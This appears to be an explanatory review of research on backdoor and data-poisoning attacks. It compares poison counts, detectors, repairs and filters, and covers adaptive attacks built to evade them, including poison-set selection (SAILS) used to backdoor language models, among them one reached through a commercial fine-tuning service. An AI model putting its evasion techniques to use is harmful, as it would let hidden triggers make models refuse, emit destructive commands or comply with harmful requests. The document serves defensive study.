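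The detector builds on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches for a trigger-like pattern. But some patterns push every image into one class even in a clean network. In one CIFAR-10 test, the search produced a pattern resembling an aeroplane, so the model classified images containing it as aeroplanes. Lukas and Kerschbaum first repair a copy of the suspect model, then search for a pattern that causes misclassification in the original but not in the copy. A weakness that all networks share should affect both models, while a planted trigger should work only on the original.

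The repair relies on the fact that a data-only attacker influences what the network learns but not which weights store it. A clean network with nearly the same weights therefore probably exists. To find it, the defender freezes one copy of the suspect model and trains another on the trusted images to minimise

classification error + λ₁ × (similarity to the frozen copy's internal representation) + λ₂ × (distance from the frozen copy's weights)

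where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part matters. Penalising similarity forces the model to represent images in a new way, which should break the link between the trigger and the target class. Penalising distance keeps the weights close to where they were, which protects accuracy.

### More poison and detection

The main sweep used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The trigger was a patch covering less than 1% of the image.

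| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | ASR | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changed labels | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, changed labels | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, changed labels | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Suppose that the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of the same width, and that the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models. The defender would then catch about 8% of backdoored models at an AUC of 0.56, about a third at 0.80, and about 80% at 0.96. So on CIFAR-10, an attacker who goes from 5 poisoned images to 20 gets a nearly perfect backdoor and would still escape detection about two-thirds of the time.

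Once the ASR on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, adding more poisoned images barely raised the AUC. This fits poorly with the idea of a trade-off, because an attacker who has already used 20 images could add many more to resist repair without making the backdoor much easier to detect.

The clean-label attacker does worse on every measure than the attacker who used 5 images. It uses 150 times as many images, and its backdoor works slightly less often and is much easier to detect.

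ImageNet attacks were also easier to detect at a similar ASR, but dataset size may not be the only reason. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch, while for ImageNet they took models that others had trained on clean data and fine-tuned them on poisoned data.

Varying the trigger from image to image, for example by slightly warping the picture, evaded the detector less well than expected, even though the detector searches for one fixed pattern. Across six published attacks on CIFAR-10, including one that warps images and one that adds reflections, the detector's AUC was never below 0.65. Lukas and Kerschbaum think that poisoning makes the model more sensitive to changes in general, so the search finds some pattern that works even if it isn't the real trigger. On ImageNet the detector was nearly perfect against four of the six attacks, but its AUC was only 0.55 and 0.63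 against the other two.

### More poison and repair

On CIFAR-10, a defender with 500 trusted images could remove a backdoor planted with 10 poisoned images by giving up about one point of clean accuracy. Removing a backdoor planted with 2,000 lowered accuracy by nearly two points. More poison made repair harder, as Lukas and Kerschbaum predicted, but 200 times as much poison only roughly doubled the loss of accuracy. The outcome depends on how much accuracy the defender will give up. If the defender had been willing to lose only one point, the attacker with 2,000 images would probably have kept a working backdoor.

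On CIFAR-10, the repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of all six published attacks to 4% or less. On ImageNet, repairing with 1% of the training data left the three attacks that change labels with an ASR of between 20% and 48%. Using 2.5% reduced the ASR of all six to 5% or less, but for that the defender needs about 31,000 correctly labelled images from a trustworthy source.

Whether the clean-label attack on ImageNet survived the repair depended on the number of poisoned examples. With 1% trusted data, the repair removed the two weaker versions but not the strongest, which used 500 images repeated 50 times each during training. Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated the images because clean-label attacks were otherwise too weak to study at that scale. An attacker who controls only the training data would have to submit 50 copies of each image, which a simple check for duplicates would catch.

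The experiments also included CLIP, OpenAI's model that matches pictures to text, fine-tuned on poisoned data. With 1% trusted data, most backdoors survived defences that stayed within the two-point limit, and removing them completely meant losing up to eight points. But the detector reliably identified the backdoored models, so someone choosing among several models to download could reject them, though this would be harder for a company that had just spent thousands of GPU-hours training its own.

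### Two attacks designed to beat the defences

The paper's abstract states that the defences "mitigate all tested attacks" and reduce accuracy by at most two percentage points. This is true of the six published attacks on ResNet-18, but two further attacks that Lukas and Kerschbaum designed against their own defences survived repair even when the defender had trusted data equal to 5% of the training set.

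One of the attacks needs only poisoned data. It teaches the model several small triggers, which the attacker combines to activate the backdoor. The repair weakens the link between each small trigger and the target class but doesn't fully remove it, so the triggers still have an effect when combined. After repair, the ASR was still at least 35% on both datasets. The detector caught this attack easily.

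The other attacker controls training and stores the backdoor in a small, randomly chosen subset of the weights, which makes it hard to undo with a repair that stays close to the original weights. This backdoor kept an ASR of at least 75%, with an AUC of at most 0.66. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a defender would catch about one in seven.

Elsewhere in the paper, a defence counts as successful if it either detects or repairs the backdoor. By that standard, the defences stopped the data-only attack but not the one in which the attacker controls training. According to the abstract, attackers who can change the weights are a greater threat.

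On ImageNet, the attack with several triggers and the ordinary patch attack each used 4,000 poisoned images. Repair with 5% trusted data cut the patch attack's ASR to 3%, but the attack with several triggers survived. Varying the number of poisoned images for the patch attack alone would therefore have overestimated how many an attacker needs for a backdoor to survive this repair.

### When ten times more poison hardly helps

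*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) also varies the number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The attacker has access to 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data and poisons a tenth of that share, which comes to 50, 250 or 500 images. The attacker picks them either at random or from the images that a clean model barely distinguishes from the target class.

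The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the smallest and largest numbers of poisoned examples. Spectral Signatures deletes training images whose internal representation is unusual for their class. STRIP checks inputs at run time by blending them with other images, since the network's predicted label tends to stay the same after blending if the input has a trigger.

| Defence | 50 random | 500 random | 50 selected | 500 selected |
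|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.9% | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.6% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 2.2% | 2.7% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| STRIP | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 13.2% |

Using ten times as many poisoned images raised the ASR after a defence by 6.0 to 7.2 points when the images were selected. When they were random, the ASR rose by at most one point, which could easily be due to chance. Fifty selected images gave a higher ASR than 500 random ones against all three defences.

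An attacker can't reach an ASR of 90% after Spectral Signatures just by adding poisoned images. Two more tenfold increases would use all 50,000 images in the dataset, and if the ASR kept rising at the same rate, it would still be only about 30%. It will probably level off sooner. In a separate sweep, He and colleagues found that the gains against defences shrank as the poisoning rate rose. They suggest this is because a larger poisoned set has to include less suitable, more easily detected images.

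Language models offer a more recent example. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, defend models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The backdoor makes the model add a hidden circuit to the design when the request contains a trigger. Before the model answers, a small second model reduces the request to what the chip has to do, leaving out remarks about style or quality, because that is where Yang and colleagues expect attackers to put triggers. The main model then scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the reduced one. The defence combines the two sets of scores:

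final score = reduced score + w × (full score − reduced score), with w = e^(−βD)

D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and β, set to 1.5 by default, controls how strict the defence is. When the two sets nearly agree, w is close to 1 and the model follows the full request, but when a trigger makes the sets differ, w shrinks and the model relies on the reduced request instead.

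Yang and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of a fine-tuning set of about 12,000 examples. The average ASR of three attacks rose from 45.5% to 97.0% without the defence, and from 1.5% to 4.7% with it.

They also explain mathematically why a stronger backdoor doesn't get through. If the trigger shifts the scores by Δ and D equals Δ, the shift that remains after the defence is Δe^(−βΔ). This is largest when Δ = 1/β, where it equals 1/(βe), so with β = 1.5 the remaining shift is at most about 0.25. Once Δ exceeds 1/β, the remaining shift falls as Δ grows, so an attacker who uses extra poison to strengthen the backdoor makes it less effective.

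The assumption that D equals Δ is weak, though. D averages over the whole vocabulary, so a trigger that changes the score of only a few tokens barely affects it. If the trigger adds 10 to the score of one token out of 100,000, D is about 0.03 and w is about 0.95, so almost the whole shift gets through. The measured success rates are better evidence for the defence than the bound. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could disguise a trigger as a functional requirement, which the small model might then keep, but they did not test such an attack.

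### When more poison helps the defender

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that works better when there are more poisoned examples. The defender adds a small side branch to the network before training. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so a branch with only a few layers can learn it quickly, while recognising real objects takes the full network. During training, extra penalties push the branch and the main network to give different answers. This keeps the backdoor in the branch, which the defender deletes after training.

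The researchers tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at a standard poisoning rate of 10%. The defence cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 94.5% to 0.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. In the same tests, two older repair methods, from 2018 and 2021, left average ASRs of 20.6% and 10.3%, although they had trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, which the decoy does not need. On a smaller network, the decoy added about 27% to the training time, while another defence that works during training took 13 times as long as normal training.

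At poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, the ASR after the defence stayed near zero in most cases. With more poison, the branch learns the trigger faster and more completely, so less of it reaches the main network. For the largest of three models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the remaining ASR was 1.26% with 1% of the data poisoned and 0.08% with 10%. The defence worked less well at the lowest rates. At 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell somewhat for two simple attacks, because a weak backdoor looks more like ordinary easy patterns and the branch absorbed some of those patterns too.

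Filters show the opposite pattern. BackdoorBench (Wu and colleagues) found that they miss more poison at high poisoning rates. One likely reason is that many filters look for a suspicious minority within each class. Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images. If an attacker relabels 500 images from other classes as "cat", they make up about 9% of the images with that label. If the attacker relabels 5,000, they make up half and are no longer a minority.

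*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data works well against backdoors at high poisoning rates but fails at low ones. The paper attributes this to how the network represents its inputs. With a lot of poison, the network learns features for the trigger that are separate from those for ordinary images, so fine-tuning can disrupt the backdoor. With little poison, the two sets of features are entangled, and fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place. The paper's solution, feature shift tuning, adds a penalty for similarity between the last layer's new and old weights, which forces the rest of the network to change its features to keep classifying images correctly.

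Fine-pruning, the 2018 repair method, was also less effective in the experiment with fewer poisoned images. It removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. When Lukas and Kerschbaum planted a patch backdoor in ResNet-18 with 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, fine-pruning with 2,500 trusted images left an ASR of 60%. In the decoy experiments, which used about 5,000 poisoned images with the same network and amount of trusted data, it left an ASR of 1.9% and reduced accuracy by less than two points. The triggers and settings were different, so the number of poisoned images may not explain the whole gap.

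Differences in the ranges tested explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that more poison makes repair harder. Lukas and Kerschbaum used between 10 and 2,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, or 0.02% to 4% of the data. In the backdoor that Wu and colleagues examined closely, ASR after fine-tuning fell sharply as the poisoned share rose from 5% to 10%, so Lukas and Kerschbaum may have stopped their sweep before reaching that point.

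Lukas and Kerschbaum could remove backdoors planted with very few images, while Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning fails on such backdoors. The repairs differ, however. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes a network that already classifies the clean images well. The repair used by Lukas and Kerschbaum changes the network even when it makes no mistakes on clean data, because it pushes the internal representation away from the old one, much as feature shift tuning does with the last layer.

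An attacker therefore can't choose the best poison count without knowing the defence. Thousands of poisoned images may overwhelm a filter but make it easier for the decoy branch to trap the backdoor. A backdoor planted with only a handful may survive ordinary fine-tuning but not a repair that forces the network to change. Combining several defences could leave the attacker with no good count, although none of these sweeps tested a combination across the whole range.

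### Small datasets, few runs and attackers who don't adapt

Most of these results come from CIFAR-10, a small dataset of tiny images. Larger sweeps take a lot of compute because each number of poisoned examples needs its own set of trained models. Poisoning one ResNet-18 took Lukas and Kerschbaum between half an hour and five hours on a fast GPU, and poisoning CLIP took 15 hours even though they only fine-tuned it. They estimate that training CLIP from scratch takes more than 10,000 GPU-hours. Their results don't show how a backdoor would behave if the poison had been in CLIP's original training data.

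The computation required also limits the number of runs. For each number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum trained ten poisoned models and repeated the experiment three times. If a detector guessed at random between ten poisoned and ten clean models, its AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.13, or by about 0.08 after averaging three independent repeats. The AUC of 0.56 for 5 poisoned images is therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the 0.80 for 20 images is clearly above it. On ImageNet they trained only three models per repeat, so the 0.57 for 100 images is very weak evidence of whether detection beats chance. Their comparison of repair methods used a single run for each attack and defence, which is enough to distinguish 4% from 60% but not from 8%.

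These experiments also favour the defender. Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned each defence by planting a patch backdoor in the defender's own model and choosing the settings that best removed it. A real defender could do the same, but in the main sweep they tested those settings against another patch attack. An attacker who used a very different trigger would face a defence that hadn't been tuned for that trigger.

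Most sweeps keep the attack fixed while the number of poisoned examples changes, whereas a real attacker would change both. The decoy defence faced three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimised the trigger on their own model to make the poison harder to trap. The most successful kept an ASR of only 1.9%, apparently because triggers optimised on one model lose their effect when the defender trains another from scratch. A simpler option for the attacker is to use less poison. The lowest rate in the decoy sweep was 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, but Lukas and Kerschbaum needed only 20 for an ASR of 99%. With so few poisoned images, the effectiveness of a defence that relies on the trigger being easy to learn is most uncertain.

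## Experiments with attackers who redesign or select their poison

Instead of adding more poison, an attacker can change how the poisoned examples look or choose more carefully which examples to poison. This takes design work and computing, but not necessarily more access to the victim's data. Against some defences, it helps the attacker far more than adding poison does.

### Blurring the clusters that filters look for

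Spectral Signatures and similar filters delete training images that form a separate cluster in a preliminary model's internal representation, and the defender then retrains on the rest. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested four of these filters on CIFAR-10 against six published attacks, each with 150 poisoned images in the target class. SPECTRE, the strongest filter, deleted at least 96% of the poisoned images in every case and only 0.2% of the clean ones. No attack kept an ASR above 8%.

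The clusters form because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. To classify a marked photograph of a dog as a cat, the model must respond more strongly to the mark than to all the dog-like features. Only poisoned images produce that response, so they end up close together and away from the real cats.

Qi and colleagues break this up by adding images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Some dog images with the trigger are labelled "cat" and others "dog", so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. To fit the training data, the model has to combine the trigger with other details of each image, which spreads the poisoned images out among the clean ones.

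But the extra images also weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. Qi and colleagues recover some of the lost strength by using fainter, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger during the attack. The table shows how one of their attacks, which blends a faint picture into the whole image, performs as the number of extra images grows. Every row uses 150 mislabelled images.

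| Extra correctly labelled images | ASR without a defence | Mislabelled images that SPECTRE deletes | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

With 150 extra images, the attacker gives up 12.5 points of ASR when there is no defence and gains about 60 points when SPECTRE is running. Beyond 200, more extra images only weaken the attack. The numbers are averages of three runs, so differences of a few points between the lower rows probably mean nothing. (SPECTRE can't really have raised the ASR from 74.1% to 78.2%.)

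The ordinary version of the blending attack reached an ASR of 69.7% with 50 poisoned images and no defence. With SPECTRE running, the redesigned version reached 69.0% with 300 images, including the extra ones. The attacker therefore needs roughly six times as much data to get past SPECTRE, or less if somebody finds a better attack. When the ordinary version used 300 poisoned images, SPECTRE still deleted 98.7% of them, leaving about four, so anyone who had tested only that version would have concluded that adding poison was hopeless.

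The extra images count towards the attacker's effort, because the attacker has to get them into the training set. Qi and colleagues don't count them as malicious, since their labels are correct and they can't plant a backdoor on their own. A second redesigned attack, which uses small patches, needed 300 extra images in addition to its 150 mislabelled ones. With them, it had an ASR of 97.5% without a defence and at least 93% after each of the four filters.

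The attacker can't scale this up. When Qi and colleagues increased the mislabelled images from 50 to 1,000, and the extra images in proportion, both attacks became much easier to filter. They attribute this to the pattern becoming statistically prominent when so many images share it, so that the model learns a strong response to it despite the correctly labelled examples. Using little poison isn't enough by itself to avoid filtering, since SPECTRE deleted 84% of the poison in the ordinary blending attack when there were only 50 images.

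Redesigning the attacks weakened them more on more realistic pictures. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the patch attack needed to control 3% of the training set and reached an ASR of 85.7%. The redesigned blending attack reached 60.8%, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary one. The network also affected how well the poison evaded the filters. When the defender trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures deleted more than half of the mislabelled images in both redesigned attacks, although the other three filters deleted none.

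### Adding a different kind of defence

Attacks that avoid forming clusters can still fail against defences that detect something else. STRIP, the run-time check that blends inputs with other images, caught 99% of triggered inputs in the patch attack at its strongest setting, but also rejected 10% of clean inputs. The attacker can respond by showing the model a fainter trigger, which is less suspicious but works less often.

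| Trigger at the time of the attack | ASR | Triggered inputs that STRIP catches | Attempts that work and get through (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1% |
| Strong | 86.5% | 70.0% | 26% |
| Faint | 59.7% | 35.0% | 39% |
| Faintest | 25.6% | 5.3% | 24% |

The last column is the ASR multiplied by the share of triggered inputs that STRIP misses. This assumes that STRIP catches successful and failed attempts equally often. The real success rates are probably lower, because STRIP detects the dominant triggers that make attempts succeed. Even on this generous estimate, an attacker who had beaten all four filters would succeed in fewer than 40% of attempts once the defender added STRIP.

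Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, cut the patch attack's ASR to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points, but the blending attack's ASR was still 72.4%. Neural attention distillation, a repair method, cut the ASR to 9.5% for the patch attack and 19.5% for the blending attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by about ten points, far more than the two that Lukas and Kerschbaum allow.

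### Making the trigger hard to reconstruct

Neural Cleanse and its successors find triggers by gradient descent. They start from a random pattern and change it a little at a time in the direction that pushes more images into the suspected target class. This works well on ordinary backdoors because many patterns that only resemble the real trigger also set them off, so the search only needs to find one of these patterns.

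In *Gradient Shaping* (NDSS 2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured this tolerance as the smallest change to the trigger that stops it from working. Across ten published attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected more tolerant backdoors more easily, and tolerance explained about 60% of the variation in the detector's AUC.

GRASP makes a backdoor less tolerant of changes to its trigger by adding training images that have a slightly wrong version of the trigger and the correct label. The model learns to respond only to a nearly exact copy. A defender searching for the trigger by gradient descent then has to start closer to it and take smaller steps to avoid jumping over it. GRASP needs only poisoned data and works with triggers from other attacks, so an attacker can add it to an existing design.

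The attack needs little extra data. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 6% of the training set, or 3,000 images on CIFAR-10, and added a tenth as many extra images, or 300. Adding more made no further difference to the tolerance.

For an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.55. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would then catch 7% of backdoored models instead of about a third. The AUC of Pixel, the best of the four detectors on this attack, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, so it would still catch about a third.

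Each AUC comes from at most 24 clean and 24 backdoored models. With so few models, random guessing would typically give an AUC about 0.08 away from 0.5, so many of the individual drops could be due to chance. The overall pattern is not due to chance, because the AUC fell in all 84 combinations of attack, detector and dataset.

GRASP also made backdoors harder to remove. When the defender retrained the model using a trigger reconstructed by one detector, ASR fell by 97.5 points for the ordinary patch attack but by only 1.5 for GRASP. Zhu and colleagues also tried a finer search, running Neural Cleanse with steps ten times smaller than the usual minimum, but its AUC stayed around 0.55.

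They also checked whether GRASP makes backdoors more vulnerable to other repairs and found little difference. Fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, for example, left an ASR of 83.2% with GRASP and 81.4% without. For each repair they chose an attack already known to survive it, so the tests show only that adding GRASP doesn't make such an attack fail.

It is less clear whether one attacker can beat both the cluster filters and the trigger search. GRASP's detection tests used 3,300 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, while Qi and colleagues found that their attacks were already much easier to filter with 1,000 mislabelled images. When Zhu and colleagues added GRASP to Qi and colleagues' blending attack, the filter Activation Clustering had an AUC of only 0.57. But Activation Clustering is one of the weaker filters, and Zhu and colleagues didn't include SPECTRE in their main tests. If a defender runs SPECTRE before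 training and a trigger search afterwards, there might be no number of poisoned images that lets this attacker evade both.

### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker can also leave the trigger alone and choose more carefully where to put it. Researchers who test language models usually pick the examples to poison at random. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison: Learning to Select Poison Sets for Stronger LLM Backdoor Attacks*, measured how much that choice matters. (Lukas and Kerschbaum's paper has the same main title, but the two are separate studies.)

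They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on between 100 and about 1,000 ordinary examples plus a handful of poisoned ones. The backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests in one task, reply with a destructive computer command in another, and agree to harmful requests in the third. Within each task, only the choice of examples to carry the trigger changed, while the model, clean data, trigger and poison count stayed the same. Across the three tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on that choice.

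An attacker can't test every set of examples, since there are about 10²¹ ways to pick nine out of 900. Examples also interact, so the ones that work best individually don't make the best set. On the refusal task, the four best single examples gave an ASR of 49% together, and four copies of the best one gave 0%. A set built one example at a time, by testing every possible addition at each step, gave 76%.

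SAILS, the method Muhamed and colleagues propose, searches directly for good combinations. The attacker fine-tunes the model separately on each of a few hundred random sets and records the strength of each resulting backdoor. The attacker then trains a small text model to predict that strength from a set's wording, uses it to rank a huge number of untested sets, fine-tunes the model on a few near the top, and feeds the results back into the predictor.

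The table gives the results for the small version of each task, with four, five and two poisoned examples respectively. The influence method uses the model's internal workings to estimate each example's effect separately, so it requires access to the model's weights.

| How the attacker picks the set | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average set) | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% |
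| At random, keeping the best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| By estimated influence, keeping the best set | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% |

On the refusal task, 82% of random sets of four poisoned examples had an ASR of 0%. A developer who tested one of these sets would probably conclude that four poisoned examples can't do harm, but a better-chosen set works almost 75% of the time.

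More than half of SAILS's improvement over a random set can be achieved by testing many random sets and keeping the best. Averaged over the tasks, a random set had an ASR of 24%, the best of 1,500 random sets had 56%, and SAILS had 77%. The share was even larger for a shopping agent with a backdoor that made it buy one particular expensive product. With two poisoned examples, random sets averaged 8.5%, the best of 750 reached 84%, and SAILS reached 91%.

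The attacker can't replace the fine-tuning runs with estimates that need less compute. In an experiment with a much smaller language model, Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000. The influence method found sets with higher estimated influence, but their actual ASR fell from 36% to 16%. A larger pool contains more candidates whose influence the method badly overestimates, and the search selects them. SAILS improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool because it kept correcting its predictor with results from real runs.

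### What the search costs

A search with 1,500 runs took about 76 GPU-hours on one Nvidia H200. Fine-tuning took nearly all of that time, at about three minutes per run. Muhamed and colleagues estimate the cost at $75 to $150 in current cloud prices. With 16 GPUs, the search would take five and a half hours.

Much of the benefit comes early. The predictor improved little after its first 500 random sets, which take about 25 GPU-hours. Gaining the last few points of ASR can take many more runs. With the smaller model, SAILS reached 68% after about 370 runs of one minute each, while a method that trained another language model to write the poison needed about 6,500 runs to reach 74%.

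The search would take much more computing if every run used the full versions of the three tasks, which had more clean data and longer training. Each full-size run took about 40 minutes, so 1,500 runs would take 1,000 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues instead trained the predictor on the small runs and tested only ten sets at full size, which took roughly 80 GPU-hours in total. This gave ASRs of 80%, 69% and 58% on the three tasks, with nine, nine and five poisoned examples respectively. Testing 120 random sets at full size took the same amount of computing and gave 58%, 49% and 48%.

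These figures exclude the compute used to develop the method. The reported experiments took between 5,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, and exploratory work roughly doubled that. An attacker who copies the method doesn't have to repeat this work.

The number of randomly chosen examples that makes an attack work is only an upper estimate of what a capable attacker needs. The gap between that number and the true minimum is harder to estimate, because Muhamed and colleagues measured ASR at a fixed number of examples and didn't look for how many random examples would match a selected set. ASR can rise very steeply with each added example at such small counts. On the refusal task, the set built up one example at a time had an ASR of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

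A lower poison count also doesn't necessarily make an attack cheaper, because searching for better examples can cost money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 random examples work as well as nine selected ones, and that the search costs $100. The search saves 11 examples, so it pays off only if getting each one into the training data costs more than about $9. That seems unlikely on a platform where anyone can upload data, but the search could save money if each example has to get past a human reviewer.

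### More clean data, but no purpose-built defence

Muhamed and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test SAILS against any purpose-built defence. Their ASRs therefore describe undefended training, and the selected sets could be easier to filter than random ones. He and colleagues found that selected images survived defences better, but they chose those images for their resemblance to the target class. SAILS selects only for the strength of the backdoor, so their result doesn't show whether its sets would also survive better. The same kind of search could directly measure what an attacker gives up to survive a defence if each run included the defence and recorded the ASR afterwards.

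The study's nearest equivalent to a defence is extra clean data. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean examples in the small tasks and left the selected poison unchanged. The ASR fell to 0% on all three tasks with full-batch training, which computes every update from the whole dataset. With the usual mini-batch training, which computes each update from a small random batch, the ASR reached up to 71% in individual runs that differed only in their random seed.

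A defender who had tested only full-batch training would have concluded that doubling the clean data solved the problem. The attacker can't rely on the surviving backdoors either, because results varied widely from run to run. Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest poison counts that gave a noticeable ASR, so a modest change in the training data could easily push an attack below that threshold. One or two more poisoned examples might have restored the attack, but they didn't test that.

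This also limits what we can conclude from the results about larger datasets. Two to nine poisoned examples were enough for Muhamed and colleagues, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 to backdoor a model that uses software tools. The two studies used different models, backdoors and training settings, and Muhamed and colleagues trained on their small datasets for 50 or 100 passes. They didn't study poison in pretraining data, where each trial run would cost far more.

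### Searching without the victim's model

SAILS needs feedback from many training runs, and in the main experiments those runs used the victim's own model. But the attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. Muhamed and colleagues also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a commercial service that accepts training data and returns a fine-tuned model for testing. With two poisoned examples among 202 and a budget of 200 runs, SAILS reached an ASR of 72%. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of 200 reached 46%. The 72% is the best of ten final candidates, and results varied by about seven points between repeated runs, so an attacker should expect somewhat less.

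An attacker who has to guess which model the victim will use gets much less from the search. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models with ten sets selected for Llama-3-8B and ten random ones, then compared how likely each model was to give the attacker's answer after the trigger. The best selected set beat the best random set on six of the nine models in two tasks, and on four of nine in the task with the destructive command. Tossing a coin would give six or more wins out of nine about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that selected poison transfers at all. In the command task, one random set worked far better on Mistral-7B than any of the selected sets.

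The clean data seems to matter less than the model. The predictor trained on small runs still picked good sets for the full tasks, which had several times as much clean data, although the attacker used ten runs on the full data to make the final choice. Many developers fine-tune models whose weights are public, so an attacker who knows which model a developer uses could test poison on it with similar data. A developer who trains a private model from scratch and doesn't offer fine-tuning prevents this.

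The adaptive attacks on the decoy-shortcut defence had the same difficulty, because the attackers had optimised their triggers on their own models. GRASP and the attacks by Qi and colleagues depend less on the victim's model because they exploit something that most networks share, such as a strong response to a consistent trigger.

For the decoy defence, the equivalent weakness would be a trigger that every network learns slowly, because the side branch would then have trouble capturing the backdoor before the main network does. The experiments in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* suggest that this is a real concern. With all four of the defence's extra training penalties in place, a trigger that subtly warps the whole image had an ASR of 1.3%. Leaving out any one penalty raised it to between 83% and 92%, while a simple blended trigger stayed at almost 0%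 in three of the four cases. The paper names attacks with more complex meaning as a possible problem for the defence and leaves them to future work. Designing such a trigger would take some ingenuity, but it might not require access to the victim's model or additional poison.

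## Experiments that keep training the model after the attack

In most of the experiments so far, researchers plant a backdoor, apply one defence, measure the attack success rate (ASR) and stop. Owners of real models often keep training them to add skills, keep up with changing data or remove a suspected backdoor, normally on data that don't contain the trigger. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor must therefore build one that survives this training, or poison the model again.

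### Measuring how long a backdoor lasts

Researchers either report the ASR after a fixed amount of clean training or count the updates until the ASR falls below a chosen level. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) call this count survivability and set the level at 50%. A backdoor with a survivability of three still works on more than half of triggered inputs after three clean updates, but not after four.

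Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A model can change more in 1,000 steps at a high rate than in 5,000 at a low one. Many experiments also end while the backdoor still works, so they give only a minimum for its lifetime.

Ratios can also mislead, because they don't show how high the ASR was at the start. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, divide the ASR after fine-tuning by the ASR at release. By this measure, an attack that edits the weights directly kept at least 98% of its ASR in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But its ASR at release was only 53%, which is too low for an attacker who needs 90%.

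### Why clean training wears backdoors away

Li and colleagues prove that clean training removes a backdoor in one simple case, where the loss (the error that training reduces) is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Poisoned data shift the lowest point, and clean data pull the model back to where it would have been. According to their theorem, it gets within a distance ε of the clean solution after

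αγ / (ε × [ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_c])

steps. Here α is the poisoned share of the original data, σ_p and σ_c are the minimum curvatures of the loss on poisoned and clean data, and γ is the maximum curvature on poisoned data. If the two minimum curvatures are equal, the number of steps is proportional to α, so doubling the poisoned share doubles the clean training needed.

Many settings of a deep network's weights fit the clean data equally well, and some of them still contain the backdoor. Since the clean data include no triggered inputs, training on them never corrects the model's response to the trigger. The backdoor fades only if training happens to change the weights it depends on.

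To see how quickly backdoors fade with further training, Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. They then updated each model on clean images that they rotated or recoloured a little more each time, to imitate data that change over the years. The success rates of all three attacks fell gradually, while clean accuracy held steady. Larger changes made the backdoors fade faster, probably because the weights had to move further.

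Backdoors planted during the original training usually outlasted those planted during a later update. Backdoors with larger or more visible triggers also lasted longer, so an attacker can gain some durability by giving up stealth.

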